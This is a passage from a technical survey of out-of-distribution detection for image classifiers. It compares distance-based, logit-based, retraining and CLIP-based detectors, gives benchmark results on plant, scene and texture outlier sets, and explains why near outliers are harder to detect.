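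The relative Mahalanobis distance tries to correct for oddities that have nothing to do with class. It fits one more bell-shaped cloud to all the training images together, ignoring their labels, and subtracts the distance to that cloud, d_0:

S(x) = −min_c [d_c(x) − d_0(x)]

In many directions the class averages barely differ, so distances there contain almost no information about the class. Suppose that, by chance, these directions add 100 to an ID image's squared distance and 60 to an outlier's. The directions that do separate the classes add 10 for the ID image, measured from its own class, and 30 for the outlier, measured from its nearest class. The totals are 110 and 90, so the plain detector ranks the outlier as more in-distribution than the ID image.

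Now suppose the distances to the overall cloud are 125 for the ID image (100 + 25) and 80 for the outlier (60 + 20). Subtracting these from the class distances gives −15 and +10, so the ID image correctly gets the higher score. Subtraction helps most with outliers that resemble ImageNet images in everything but their class. But it can also discard useful evidence, because if an image is very unusual in a direction unrelated to any class, both distances are large and mostly cancel.

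Mahalanobis++, which Müller and Hein proposed in 2025, changes the features instead. As Lee and Kang describe it, the method divides each feature vector by its length, then computes the class averages, covariance matrix and distances as before. It does this because feature vectors vary in length even within a class, which doesn't fit the assumption of identical clouds.

For example, if a class average is (6, 8) and features vary equally in all directions, an ID image at (9, 12) points in the same direction as the average but is 1.5 times as long. Its squared distance from the average is 25, while an outlier at (5, 4) has a squared distance of only 17. After division by length, the class average and the ID image are both at (0.6, 0.8), so the squared distance is 0 for the ID image and 0.06 for the outlier. However, length can be informative, and dividing by it makes an outlier with weak features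 that happen to point toward a class look like a typical member of that class.

The k-nearest-neighbor detector drops the bell-shaped clouds. As *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes it, the score depends on the distance from the image's features to the k-th closest feature vector in the training set:

S(x) = −‖h − h_(k)‖

A nearest-neighbor detector helps when a class has several clusters. If photographs of one dog breed form an indoor cluster and an outdoor cluster, the class average lies in the empty space between them. The Mahalanobis detector would give a high score to an outlier in that space, but a nearest-neighbor detector would give it a low score because it has no close neighbors. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single odd or mislabeled training image, but it can lower the scores of ID images from small clusters.

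The detector has to store the training features, which take about 10 gigabytes for 1.2 million images with 2,048 features each at four bytes per number. Like every distance-based detector, it will also miss an outlier that the network maps close to in-distribution images.

### Combining features and logits: ViM

Feature distance and logits can fail on different images, so some detectors use both. ViM, a 2022 method whose name is short for virtual-logit matching, adds a logit for an imaginary "outlier" class. It first finds the directions in which the training features vary most. For a ResNet-50, these might be 1,000 of the 2,048 dimensions. It then measures r(x), the length of the part of an image's feature vector that lies outside those directions, and subtracts a multiple of it from the energy score:

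S(x) = ln Σ_c exp(f_c) − α r(x)

The constant α puts the two terms on a similar scale. It is the average maximum logit of the training images divided by their average r(x), so the virtual logit α r(x) is typically about as large as a real logit.

If images A and B from above have virtual logits of 14 and 3, A's ViM score is 12.13 − 14 = −1.87 and B's is 4.07 − 3 = 1.07. ViM rates B as more in-distribution, even though A has a far higher energy score, because A's features have a large component that training images rarely have. If the classifier included the virtual class in its softmax, A would have an 87% probability of belonging to that class and B would have a 26% probability.

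ViM can miss an outlier whose features stay within the directions in which training features mostly vary and also produce high logits. This could happen with a species that is not in ImageNet but shares most of its visible parts with one that is.

### Retraining the last layer: MOS

MOS, the method of Huang and Li, takes its eight groups of classes from ImageNet's own hierarchy: animal, artifact, geological formation, fungus, natural object, person, plant and miscellaneous. Each group gets an additional class called "others", and the softmax formula applies within each group separately. The detector then uses the lowest "others" probability:

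S(x) = −min_k p_others,k

For an image of a golden retriever, the correct answer is "golden retriever" in the animal group and "others" in the remaining seven. The training loss adds up the errors in all eight groups. Each training image serves as an outlier for seven groups, so MOS needs no outside outliers. A training method by Liu and colleagues instead uses a separate collection of outliers and penalizes the network when the outliers' energy scores are too high or those of ID images are too low.

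Suppose the "others" probability for a golden retriever is 0.05 in the animal group and above 0.95 in the rest. Its score is then −0.05. An image that fits no group might have a lowest "others" probability of 0.80 and a score of −0.80. Confusion between huskies and malamutes lowers the maximum softmax probability but has little effect on this score, because both are in the animal group and its "others" probability stays low.

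The same design makes unfamiliar animals hard to detect. In training, the "others" images for the animal group show artifacts, plants, rocks and so on, but never animals from outside ImageNet. A giraffe may therefore get a low "others" probability in the animal group and be scored as familiar.

MOS requires class labels, a grouping of the classes and new training, which took 20,000 steps in Huang and Li's main experiments. If the classes have no known hierarchy, Huang and Li suggest forming the groups by averaging the features of each class and clustering the averages.

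### Comparing images with words: MCM and NegLabel

CLIP and similar image-text models learn from captioned pictures. They turn an image and a phrase into vectors that point in similar directions when the image and phrase match. A user can therefore build a classifier from a list of class names, without any training images. In this setting, an outlier is an image that belongs to none of the named classes. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, note that the model's pretraining data may well include such images.

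MCM, short for maximum concept matching, is the softmax score for such a classifier. Rozumnyi and colleagues write it as follows, where cos is the cosine similarity between the image vector and a name vector:

a(x, t) = exp(cos(x, t) / τ)

S(x) = max_c a(x, t_c) / Σ_j a(x, t_j)

The constant τ, called the temperature, magnifies small differences in similarity. It is set to 0.01, so a class name that leads another by 0.05 in similarity gets e⁵, or about 148, times the softmax probability. MCM shares the main weakness of softmax. It measures how far the best-matching class name is ahead of the others, so an image that matches all of them badly can still get a high score.

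NegLabel gives the picture alternatives to match. It takes words from WordNet, a large database of English words, and keeps those least similar to the ID class names as negative labels. The score is the share of the total similarity that goes to the ID names:

S(x) = Σ_ID a(x, t) / [Σ_ID a(x, t) + Σ_negative a(x, t)]

Suppose a photograph of fireworks has a similarity of 0.26 to the class name "spotlight", 0.24 to "volcano", and much less to every other class name. MCM gives it a score of 0.88. If "fireworks" is a negative label with a similarity of 0.31, NegLabel gives it a score below 0.01.

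A weakness of NegLabel's word selection is that it may discard "giraffe" because the word resembles "zebra" and "hartebeest". A photograph of a giraffe would then have no good negative label to match, though related words might still help.

Adding more words doesn't necessarily solve this. Chen and colleagues model each negative label as matching an ID image with average probability q1 and an outlier with average probability q2. With m labels, an outlier is expected to match m(q2 − q1) more of them than an ID image does, while the random spread in the number of matches grows only with the square root of m. More labels should therefore help as long as q2 is larger than q1.

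But a longer selection from the same word list includes words closer to the ID names, which raises q1 until the advantage disappears. A bigger dictionary adds rare words that match almost no image, and synonyms that match the same images and so add little information. Chen and colleagues instead add invented labels such as "white creature" and "valuable item", which can match many kinds of outliers.

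### What each detector requires

Lee and Kang compare detectors by what each needs before it can score an image, since a user may have a trained classifier but neither its training data nor outliers for choosing constants. The table assumes that the Mahalanobis methods use only the second-to-last layer.

| Detector | Data needed besides the model | Class labels or names | Constant to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
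| Maximum softmax, maximum logit, energy | None | No | None in the usual form |
| KL matching | Held-out ID images | No | None |
| ReAct | Features of ID images | No | Percentile for the cap |
| ASH, SCALE | None | No | Pruning or scaling percentile |
| Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis, Mahalanobis++ | Features of the training images | Labels | None |
| k-nearest neighbors | Features of the training images | No | k |
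| ViM | Features of the training images | No | Number of main directions |
| MOS | Training images | Labels and groups | Number of groups and training settings |
| MCM | None | Names | Temperature |
| NegLabel | A large word list | Names | Temperature and number of negative labels |

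## Which detectors do best on plants, scenes and textures?

The ranking of detectors on the four-set benchmark changes from one outlier set to the next. Huang and Li's 2021 comparison shows this clearly because all its detectors start from the same network, a ResNetv2-101 from Google's BiT family trained to classify ImageNet-1K images. Differences between the rows therefore come from the detectors and, for MOS, from its retrained last layer. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

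| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 63.69 | 79.98 | 81.44 | 82.73 | 76.96 |
| ODIN | 62.69 | 71.67 | 76.27 | 81.31 | 72.99 |
| Energy | 64.91 | 65.33 | 73.02 | 80.87 | 71.03 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.34 | 88.43 | 89.75 | 52.23 | 81.69 |
| KL matching | 27.36 | 67.52 | 72.61 | 49.70 | 54.30 |
| GradNorm | 50.03 | 46.48 | 60.86 | 61.42 | 54.70 |
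| MOS | 9.28 | 40.63 | 49.54 | 60.43 | 39.97 |

ODIN divides the logits by a large constant and changes the pixels slightly before computing the softmax score. GradNorm, which Huang and colleagues introduced later in 2021, measures how much a training step toward equal probabilities for all classes would change the last layer's weights. The change is usually larger for ImageNet images. The GradNorm paper used the same network, and its results match Huang and Li's to the second decimal for the four older detectors that both papers tested, so the GradNorm row belongs in the same table.

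MOS accepts 928 of the 10,000 plant photographs as in-distribution. Mahalanobis accepts 9,634, which is worse than the 9,500 that random scores would accept. On Textures, Mahalanobis beats MOS by eight points, and KL matching beats both. On the two scene sets, MOS leads and GradNorm comes second, while KL matching drops to about the level of the energy score.

Mahalanobis has the second-best FPR95 on Textures but the lowest AUROC of the seven detectors, 72.10%. It rejects 48% of the textures, and each of those scores below at least 95% of ImageNet images. For the AUROC to be only 72%, the remaining textures must score above an ImageNet image about half the time, so Mahalanobis does no better than chance on them.

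### Why plants are easy for most detectors

Plants are the easiest outliers for five of the seven detectors in the table, possibly because ImageNet-1K has hardly any plant classes. A photograph of poison oak matches no class well, so its top probability and its logits stay low. This can't be the full explanation, because GradNorm does slightly better on SUN and Mahalanobis does worst of all on plants.

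Mahalanobis also fails on other networks. On a DenseNet-121, Huang and colleagues measured an FPR95 on plants of 97.36% for Mahalanobis and 36.39% for the energy score. They suspect the large number of classes is the cause, but changing how the detector measures distance removes most of the problem. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC on plants of 63.67% for plain Mahalanobis and 87.24% for relative Mahalanobis, both on a ResNet-50. The plants are apparently quite ordinary in the many feature directions that have little to do with class, which makes it harder for plain Mahalanobis to detect what is unusual about them.

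Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length. On one of the networks that Lee and Kang tested, its AUROC is 98.91% on plants and 91.50% on textures, which reverses the order from 2021. Plants are therefore far from ImageNet's classes, as the explanation requires, but a detector needs a suitable measure of that distance.

MOS probably also benefits because an unfamiliar plant looks nothing like the classes in its large animal and artifact groups. But part of its lead may not depend on the groups being meaningful. When Huang and Li assigned the 1,000 classes to eight groups at random, MOS still beat maximum softmax on three of the four sets, though classification accuracy fell by about one point.

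For image-text models, the vocabulary matters more than the number of plant classes. WordNet contains thousands of plant names, and NegLabel can match a photograph to one of them. Chen and colleagues tested different kinds of negative labels on the same CLIP model. FPR95 on plants was 1.40% with only specific names and 13.94% with only their invented labels, such as "white creature".

### Why textures split the detectors

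Texture photographs usually show a repeating pattern that fills the frame, with no object or background. They could therefore differ from ImageNet photographs in low-level properties such as edges, colors and repetition. Training does little to make a classifier's logits reflect these differences, but its features may still contain them.

Several results on ResNet-50 support this explanation. In the *Local Flatness* comparison, ViM has an AUROC of 97.97% on textures, against 88.70% for the energy score. ViM differs from the energy score only by its feature term, so that term must account for the gain. The term doesn't help on plants, where ViM is about one point behind the energy score. Conversely, Relative Mahalanobis removes much of the evidence that is unrelated to class, and its AUROC on textures is 3.7 points lower than that of plain Mahalanobis.

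A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K has 2,048 features and 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 directions in the feature space have no effect on the logits. In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) argue that training changes these directions little, because changing them doesn't reduce the classification error. They found that such directions separate distant outliers from ImageNet images better than the full features do. They select directions by how little each one influences the logits, whereas ViM selects them by how little the training features vary along them.

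Detectors can also look for low-level information in earlier layers. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, computed the MCM score at several layers of CLIP and averaged the results. They used unlabeled ImageNet images to choose the combination of layers whose scores were most concentrated. With a ViT-B/16 image encoder, this lowered FPR95 on Textures from 57.34% to 25.51% but raised it on SUN from 37.41% to 45.58%.

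The apparent trade-off between scene and texture detection depends on the encoder. With ViT-B/32, which divides the image into larger patches, the same method improved detection on all four sets, including gains of about 22 points each on plants and textures. When limited to a single layer, most of the networks did best with the final one. This suggests that early layers contain useful evidence about textures but can't detect outliers well by themselves.

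Chen and colleagues' results are harder to explain by low-level statistics alone. They used CLIP's final output throughout and changed only the negative labels. FPR95 on Textures was 57.62% with specific names as labels and 18.74% with invented labels that combine an adjective and a general noun. CLIP's final output therefore contains enough information to recognize most textures as textures. With the specific names, the detector lacked a suitable label, because few nouns describe a surface that is dotted or woven.

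The general nouns in that experiment include "pattern", which suits Textures, and "landscape", "scene" and "vista", which suit SUN and Places. Someone who knew the benchmark could have picked these nouns to match its datasets. Chen and colleagues report that many other lists also bring large improvements, which makes the choice less worrying.

Low-level differences between texture images and ImageNet images explain why ViM and Mahalanobis do so well on textures with a ResNet-50. Why the logit scores do poorly is easier to explain by ImageNet's classes, which almost all name objects. A woven surface can resemble several fabric and garment classes, which may also be why MOS does much worse on textures than on plants.

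### Why scenes are hard

Scene photographs often show many objects, such as the boats, bridges and people in a picture of an urban canal, and any of them can raise a logit. Some of these objects belong to ImageNet classes, which makes the photograph a mislabeled outlier. This happens much less with plants. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared full outlier sets with cleaned samples and found that FPR95 was lower on all 11 cleaned sets, but by only 0.7 points on iNaturalist plants.

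All seven detectors in the 2021 table have a higher FPR95 on Places than on SUN, by 1.3 to 14.4 points. Because the two scene sets overlap, differences in the photographs themselves probably cause most of this gap. More objects per photograph in Places could explain the difference, as could framing or image quality.

GL-MCM, which adds a score for individual patches to CLIP's score for the whole image, gives weaker support. On ViT-B/16, it improves on MCM by about 7 points on each scene set and by 13.5 points on plants. If crowded outlier images were the main problem, the largest gain should be on scenes. The test isn't decisive, because a patch score also raises the scores of ImageNet photographs with small objects, which helps against every kind of outlier.

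Scenes also resemble ImageNet's landscape classes, and sky, grass and water appear in the background of many other training photographs. This may explain why KL matching is much worse on scenes than on plants. The classifier often splits its probability between lakeside and seashore when shown a photograph from the lakeside class, and it could do much the same with a photograph of a lagoon.

LoCoOp, which adapts CLIP with a few ImageNet images per class, tests the role of backgrounds more directly. It learns the wording around the class names and treats the background regions of its training images as outliers. With one image per class, its FPR95 is lower than GL-MCM's by 7.8 points on SUN, 6.2 on Places and 5.4 on Textures, but 4.3 points higher on plants. Treating backgrounds as outliers thus helps most on scenes.

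### Progress on ResNet-50

GradNorm's 16.33-point lead came from a comparison that left out KL matching, which has a slightly better average on the same network (54.30% against GradNorm's 54.70%). KL matching does better on plants and textures, and GradNorm does better on both scene sets.

Most later work moved to ResNet-50, and this change alone altered the scores. The energy score has an average FPR95 of 71.03% on the ResNetv2-101 and 57.48% on the ResNet-50 used by Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*. GradNorm's 54.70% from 2021 can't be set beside the ResNet-50 results of its successors for this reason. Hassan and colleagues reran the older detectors on one ResNet-50, which gives a fairer history:

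| Detector | Introduced | Average FPR95 (%) | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 2016 | 64.76 | 82.82 |
| Energy | 2020 | 57.48 | 87.05 |
| ReAct | 2021 | 30.77 | 93.27 |
| ASH | 2022 | 22.83 | 95.12 |
| SCALE | 2023 | 21.89 | 95.32 |
| Catalyst with ReAct | 2026 | 17.02 | 96.18 |

ReAct brought the largest single improvement, nearly 27 points, by capping the features. Catalyst improves on the energy score by 40 points in total with the same trained network. The best detector in the table still accepts about one outlier in six.

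Catalyst multiplies the ReAct score by a second number. Each feature in a ResNet-50 is the average of a small grid of activations. Catalyst takes the mean, standard deviation or maximum of each grid, caps these values and sums them over all 2,048 grids to get the multiplier. Hassan and colleagues argue that detectors lose useful information when they use only the averages. On ResNet-50, however, the version that uses the mean, which is the ordinary feature, does best. The standard deviation (17.46%) and maximum (17.64%) versions are slightly worse. The lost information therefore can't explain the gain on this network, although those two versions beat the mean on some others. The paper's headline improvement of 22.25% is relative, and refers to a drop of 4.87 points from SCALE's 21.89% to 17.02%.

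The averages don't show where the newer detectors improved, but separate results for plants and textures partly do. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) chose the settings of ReAct and ASH by holding out some ImageNet classes. On a ResNet-50, it reports AUROCs of 95.05% on plants and 91.87% on textures for ReAct, and 96.73% and 96.48% for ASH. The energy score has 90.63% and 88.70% in the *Local Flatness* comparison. Compared with the energy score, ReAct improves more on plants than on textures, while ASH improves more on textures and almost closes the gap between the two. These numbers come from different papers, so differences of about a point mean little.

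### Image-text models and intermediate layers

Most of the best recent results with image-text models use the same frozen encoder, CLIP ViT-B/16. The FPR95 values below are comparable with one another, but not with the ResNet tables above, because CLIP was trained on a very large collection of captioned images. The methods also differ in how much additional data they use.

| Method | Data used besides the class names | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
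|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | None | 30.91 | 37.59 | 44.69 | 57.77 | 42.74 |
| GL-MCM | None | 17.42 | 30.75 | 37.62 | 55.20 | 35.25 |
| Fixed layer fusion | Unlabeled ImageNet images | 15.98 | 45.58 | 35.71 | 25.51 | 30.70 |
| NegLabel | Word list | 1.91 | 20.53 | 35.59 | 43.56 | 25.40 |
| Names plus invented labels | Word list | 1.54 | 13.66 | 29.32 | 25.52 | 17.51 |
| LoCoOp | 1 image per class | 21.67 | 22.98 | 31.41 | 49.79 | 31.46 |
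| ID-Like | 1 image per class | 14.57 | 44.02 | 41.74 | 26.77 | 31.78 |
| Local-Prompt | 4 images per class | 9.65 | 20.40 | 29.39 | 51.20 | 27.66 |
| Voyager | 4 images per class, 5,078 web images | 3.93 | 21.65 | 21.88 | 27.96 | 18.86 |

The rows for NegLabel and for names plus invented labels come from Chen and colleagues. The other results appear in *Not All Layers Are Equal* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe, 2026), which introduced Voyager.

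Voyager addresses a weakness of fixed layer fusion, which uses the same layers for every image, by training a small network, the router, to choose a set of layers for each image. Each set has at most nine of the encoder's twelve layers, always including the final one, and the detection score is the average over the chosen layers. When De la Jara and colleagues used the correct answers to find the best layers for each image, these often included early and middle layers of ViT-B/16, especially for textures. For scenes, the choices were spread more evenly.

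The router needs examples of outliers to learn which layers to use. The 2026 paper collected them from Wikimedia Commons, using labels at least two steps from every ImageNet class in WordNet. This keeps ImageNet classes out but doesn't exclude plants or landscapes like those in the test. When cropped parts of ImageNet images replaced the web images, the average FPR95 rose from 18.86% to 26.71%. That is still four points lower than with fixed layer fusion, so choosing layers for each image does help. But about two thirds of Voyager's lead over fixed fusion depends on the web images.

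De la Jara and colleagues compared Voyager with methods that learn from a few images and with several that need no training, but not with NegLabel or the invented labels. The invented labels have a better average, 17.51%, without any training images, and do better on every set except Places, where Voyager leads by more than seven points.

A gap of 1.35 points between the two averages is too small to rank these methods, because papers differ by more than that on MCM alone. With the same encoder and the same four sets, MCM's average is 42.27% in the 2025 paper on layer fusion, 42.74% in the Voyager paper and 43.93% in Chen and colleagues' paper. Results are closer for NegLabel on a larger CLIP model, with an average of 23.88% in Chen and colleagues' paper and 23.80% in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026).

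Image-text models detect the plant set almost perfectly, but they do not lead on every dataset. On Textures, using invented labels gives an AUROC of 93.86%, while ViM reaches 97.97% on a ResNet-50. The two texture sets differ by 480 images, which is unlikely to explain the four-point gap. ViM does worse with CLIP. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on ViT-B/16, its AUROC on Textures is 87.18%, only slightly above the energy score's 86.76%.

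### Lower scores from different tests

Two papers report much lower error rates, but neither belongs in the tables above. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2024) reports an average FPR95 of 3.7% on ImageNet-1K. Its method gives the classifier an additional output that learns how much to sharpen or soften the probabilities for each image, then combines the classifier's energy score with ASH. The average FPR95 was 40.0% for the new score alone and 16.7% for ASH alone.

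LeVine and colleagues use a ResNet-101 in their experiments, but their ReAct results come from a ResNet-50 because they couldn't reproduce them on the larger network. The comparison therefore mixes backbones as well as training methods. The 3.7% average is also surprisingly low, because some of the benchmark's outlier photographs contain ImageNet objects, which a good detector should accept.

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even lower FPR95 of 1.40% with CLIP ViT-B/16. Its method, DART, adapts during the test. DART sorts each batch into likely ImageNet images and likely outliers, averages the features of each group, and scores images by their distance to the two averages. The averages then carry over to the next batch. In the main experiments, half of each batch consists of outliers from a single set, so DART can learn what the current outliers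 look like. When a stream mixed all five of the paper's outlier sets, DART's AUROC on a ResNet-50 was only 68.08%.

The DART paper uses the usual four sets plus ImageNet-O, but its test must differ from the one in the CLIP table in some other way too. The paper reports an average FPR95 of 14.40% for MCM. With the MCM results in the CLIP table, the average over the five sets would be at least 34%, even if MCM made no errors on ImageNet-O. DART's advantage over MCM within its own paper is meaningful, but its 1.40% can't be used to rank it among the methods in the CLIP table.

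### What an average over four sets hides

LoCoOp and ID-Like have nearly the same average FPR95, 31.46% and 31.78%. Both adapt the same CLIP encoder with one image per class, yet LoCoOp is 21 points better on SUN and ID-Like is 23 points better on Textures. A likely reason is that they learn from different artificial outliers. LoCoOp uses the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs, which often look like scenes, while ID-Like uses crops of the training images, and many small crops look like close-ups of a surface.

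Chance can affect results with so few training images, but it probably doesn't explain differences this large. *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (2026) repeated its experiments several times with two other methods of this kind, FA and SCT. Their averages are also close, at 29.91% and 29.25%, but SCT is 8.4 points better on SUN and FA is 8.6 points better on Textures. The standard deviations on these sets range from 0.7 to 3.1 points.

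The tie between LoCoOp and ID-Like depends on the weight of each set. If SUN and Places counted as one set, the average FPR95 would be 32.9% for LoCoOp and 28.1% for ID-Like. FPR95 on a mixture of outliers is the weighted average of the values on its parts, because the threshold depends only on ID images. If plants and textures split the non-scene outliers equally, LoCoOp is better when scenes make up more than about 49% of all outliers, and ID-Like is better below that. Scenes make up 50% of the four-set benchmark, so the two methods score about the same on it.

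## Why are near outliers harder to detect than far ones?

The four-set average mixes outliers of very different difficulty. OpenOOD v1.5 instead reports one average for near outliers (SSB-hard and NINCO) and one for far outliers (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O). Every detector it tested on ImageNet-1K does worse on the near group. This is partly because Zhang and colleagues put the sets with the lowest scores into that group, but the grouping doesn't explain the size of the gap or why newer detectors have widened it.

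### What "near" can mean

An outlier can be near to ImageNet in content, as a giraffe is near to a zebra, or in image statistics, meaning that its colors, textures, framing and sharpness resemble those of ImageNet photographs. "Near" can also mean that detectors often miss the outlier. An outlier can be near in one sense and far in another. For example, a cartoon of a giraffe is near in content but far in image statistics.

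The introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines near outliers by their distance from the training images in feature space and predicts that closer outliers will be harder to detect. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) computes four distances for each outlier set from CLIP features and clusters the sets into near, mid and far. When the ID data are Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small images in 200 classes, the scene collections iSUN and LSUN are in the near group. OpenOOD, in which Zhang and colleagues grouped outliers by content, counts scenes as far outliers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Some studies use additional groups, such as the "extreme" and "synthetic" outliers in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026).

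An outlier's distance from ImageNet can be a poor guide to how hard it is to detect. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested four sets that many papers call far: iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. They set a threshold on an image's highest cosine similarity to ImageNet so that 95% of ImageNet images passed. Between 93.7% and 99.3% of the outliers passed too. By this measure, the outliers are about as close to ImageNet as its own test images are, yet good detectors separate most of them from ImageNet images.

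Near outliers aren't always harder to detect when the groups are based on content. When CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution dataset, OpenOOD's near group contains CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which show objects, and its far group contains digits, textures and scenes. The maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 80.27% on the near group and 77.76% on the far group, so the far outliers are harder for this method. ViM has the usual order, with 74.98% on near outliers and 81.70% on far ones.

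ImageNet provides better evidence that similar content makes detection harder. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) tested a ResNet-50 with the softmax score on the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which sorts new classes into an easy and a hard group by how similar they are to the training classes. AUROC, averaged over five runs, was 80.16% on the easy group and 75.01% on the hard group. Both groups come from ImageNet-21K, so the photographs have the same origin and differ mainly in what they show. The hard group is SSB-hard, the larger of OpenOOD's two near sets.

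### The gap in OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues tested the detectors on one public ResNet-50. Only MOS trains the network further. The table gives AUROC in percent for the detectors described earlier.

| Detector | Near | Far | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 76.02 | 85.23 | 9.21 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 76.99 | 86.38 | 9.39 |
| MOS | 72.85 | 82.75 | 9.90 |
| KL matching | 76.64 | 87.60 | 10.96 |
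| Maximum logit | 76.46 | 89.57 | 13.11 |
| Energy | 75.89 | 89.47 | 13.58 |
| ReAct | 77.38 | 93.67 | 16.29 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 90.25 | 17.29 |
| ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 | 17.57 |
| Mahalanobis | 55.44 | 74.25 | 18.81 |
| k-nearest neighbors | 71.10 | 90.18 | 19.08 |
| ViM | 72.08 | 92.68 | 20.60 |

ASH raises AUROC over softmax by 10.51 points on the far sets but by only 2.15 points on the near sets, even though the far sets had less room for improvement. AUROC is the share of pairs of one ID image and one outlier that a method ranks correctly. On the far sets, ASH cuts the share of wrongly ranked pairs by 71%, from 14.77% to 4.26%. On the near sets, it cuts that share by 9%, from 23.98% to 21.83%.

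ViM and the nearest-neighbor detector outperform softmax on the far sets but trail it on the near sets by about four and five points, respectively. MOS, which won the 2021 comparison on the four-set benchmark, scores below softmax on both groups here, though on a different network.

Zhang and colleagues found that methods with a higher far AUROC tend to have a higher near AUROC, but that progress on the near sets has been slower. They suggest this is because researchers mostly designed and tested their detectors on far sets. That is plausible for the detectors in this table, which are all older than the benchmark.

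The near group is itself uneven. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, give AUROC for each set, again with a public ResNet-50:

| Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 72.1 | 80.2 | 84.8 | 82.5 | 88.3 |
| Energy | 72.4 | 79.5 | 89.2 | 88.7 | 90.6 |
| k-nearest neighbors | 63.8 | 80.0 | 85.9 | 96.0 | 83.8 |
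| ASH | 73.1 | 83.2 | 93.2 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| SCALE | 77.2 | 85.2 | 93.8 | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| Linear probe | 96.8 | 93.6 | 97.1 | 99.3 | 99.8 |

For softmax, NINCO is only 2.3 points harder than Textures but 8.1 points easier than SSB-hard, so much of the gap between near and far outliers comes from SSB-hard. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* documents that mislabeled images also lower the scores on some sets.

The last row gives the AUROC of a linear classifier that Long and colleagues trained on the network's features to separate ImageNet images from half of each outlier set. On SSB-hard, the classifier reaches 96.8%, almost 20 points more than the best detector. They conclude that the features contain the information needed to distinguish ImageNet from SSB-hard, but current detectors fail to use it.

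The probe has been trained on labeled examples of the outliers it must find. For SSB-hard that is 24,500 images, enough to learn what many of the 980 new classes look like. A post-hoc detector has no such examples and has to guess in which direction an unknown class will differ. The probe's 96.8% is better read as an upper limit on detection when the outliers are known in advance.

### Why a similar class hides an outlier

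A classifier learns features that separate its training classes. It needs features for stripes, horns and head shape to separate a zebra from a hartebeest, but it needs none to separate a hartebeest from a giraffe, which is not an ImageNet-1K class. A giraffe photograph therefore activates many of the same features as ImageNet animals, such as fur, thin legs and dry grass, and some animal class gets a high logit. A close-up of woven cloth or an unfamiliar plant activates few of these combinations of features, so no class gets a high logit.

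Far outliers often differ from familiar images in appearance as well as in class, which gives a detector a second source of evidence. Wang and colleagues recorded the strongest activation after each of the four blocks of a small network, a ResNet-18 trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. For images from the other six classes, the activations in the early blocks were almost the same as for familiar test images, and differences appeared only late in the network. Some other datasets, such as the house numbers in SVHN, produced very different activations from the start.

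SVHN images stood out in the early activations, but their late activations looked more like those of familiar images. An outlier can therefore be unusual in the first layers and still look ordinary at the layer where most detectors take their measurements.

Long and colleagues turn the idea that a classifier only learns differences into mathematics. Suppose each training class is a bell-shaped cloud with center μ_i in the space of inputs. They call the directions in which the class centers differ the semantic difference space:

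S = span(μ_1 − μ_2, …, μ_{k−1} − μ_k)

Under some assumptions about training, a linear classifier's weights provably shrink to zero in every direction outside S. Two groups of images whose centers differ only outside S then produce the same distribution of outputs, however far apart the centers are.

Their toy example has four classes in four dimensions, with centers at (2, 2, 2, 2), (2, −2, 2, 2), (−2, 2, 2, 2) and (−2, −2, 2, 2). The classes differ only in the first two coordinates. Outliers centered at (2, 2, −2, −2) lie 5.7 units from the first class but match it in those two coordinates, and softmax separates them from it with an AUROC of 50.5%, about chance. Outliers centered at (0, 2, 2, 2) are only 2 units away, and the AUROC is 78.4%. The nearer outliers are easier to detect because they differ from the class in a direction the classifier has learned.

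The theorem covers scores computed from the classifier's outputs. A detector such as ViM also uses feature directions that don't affect those outputs. Far outliers tend to be unusual in these directions, as the results on textures suggested. A new animal from the same photo source differs little from the training images in them, but ViM's feature term still adds noise to the score. That would explain why ViM has the largest gap in the OpenOOD table.

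### Dog breeds and the fineness of the labels

If detection depends on the differences a classifier has learned, changing the labels should change which outliers it can detect, even when many of the training images stay the same. Long and colleagues tested this with the dogs in ImageNet-1K, of which they count 126 classes. They picked 100 of these at random and trained a ResNet-50 in two ways:

- With breeds merged, all 100 breeds form a single class "dog", and 99 other ImageNet classes bring the total back to 100.
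- With breeds separate, each of the 100 breeds is its own class and there are no other classes.

They then tested whether detectors could tell the 100 familiar breeds from two sets of outliers, the 26 remaining breeds and 20 non-dog classes. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Detector | New breeds, merged | New breeds, separate | Non-dogs, merged | Non-dogs, separate |
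|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 51.4 | 74.0 | 81.1 | 95.2 |
| Energy | 52.2 | 76.2 | 80.7 | 97.8 |
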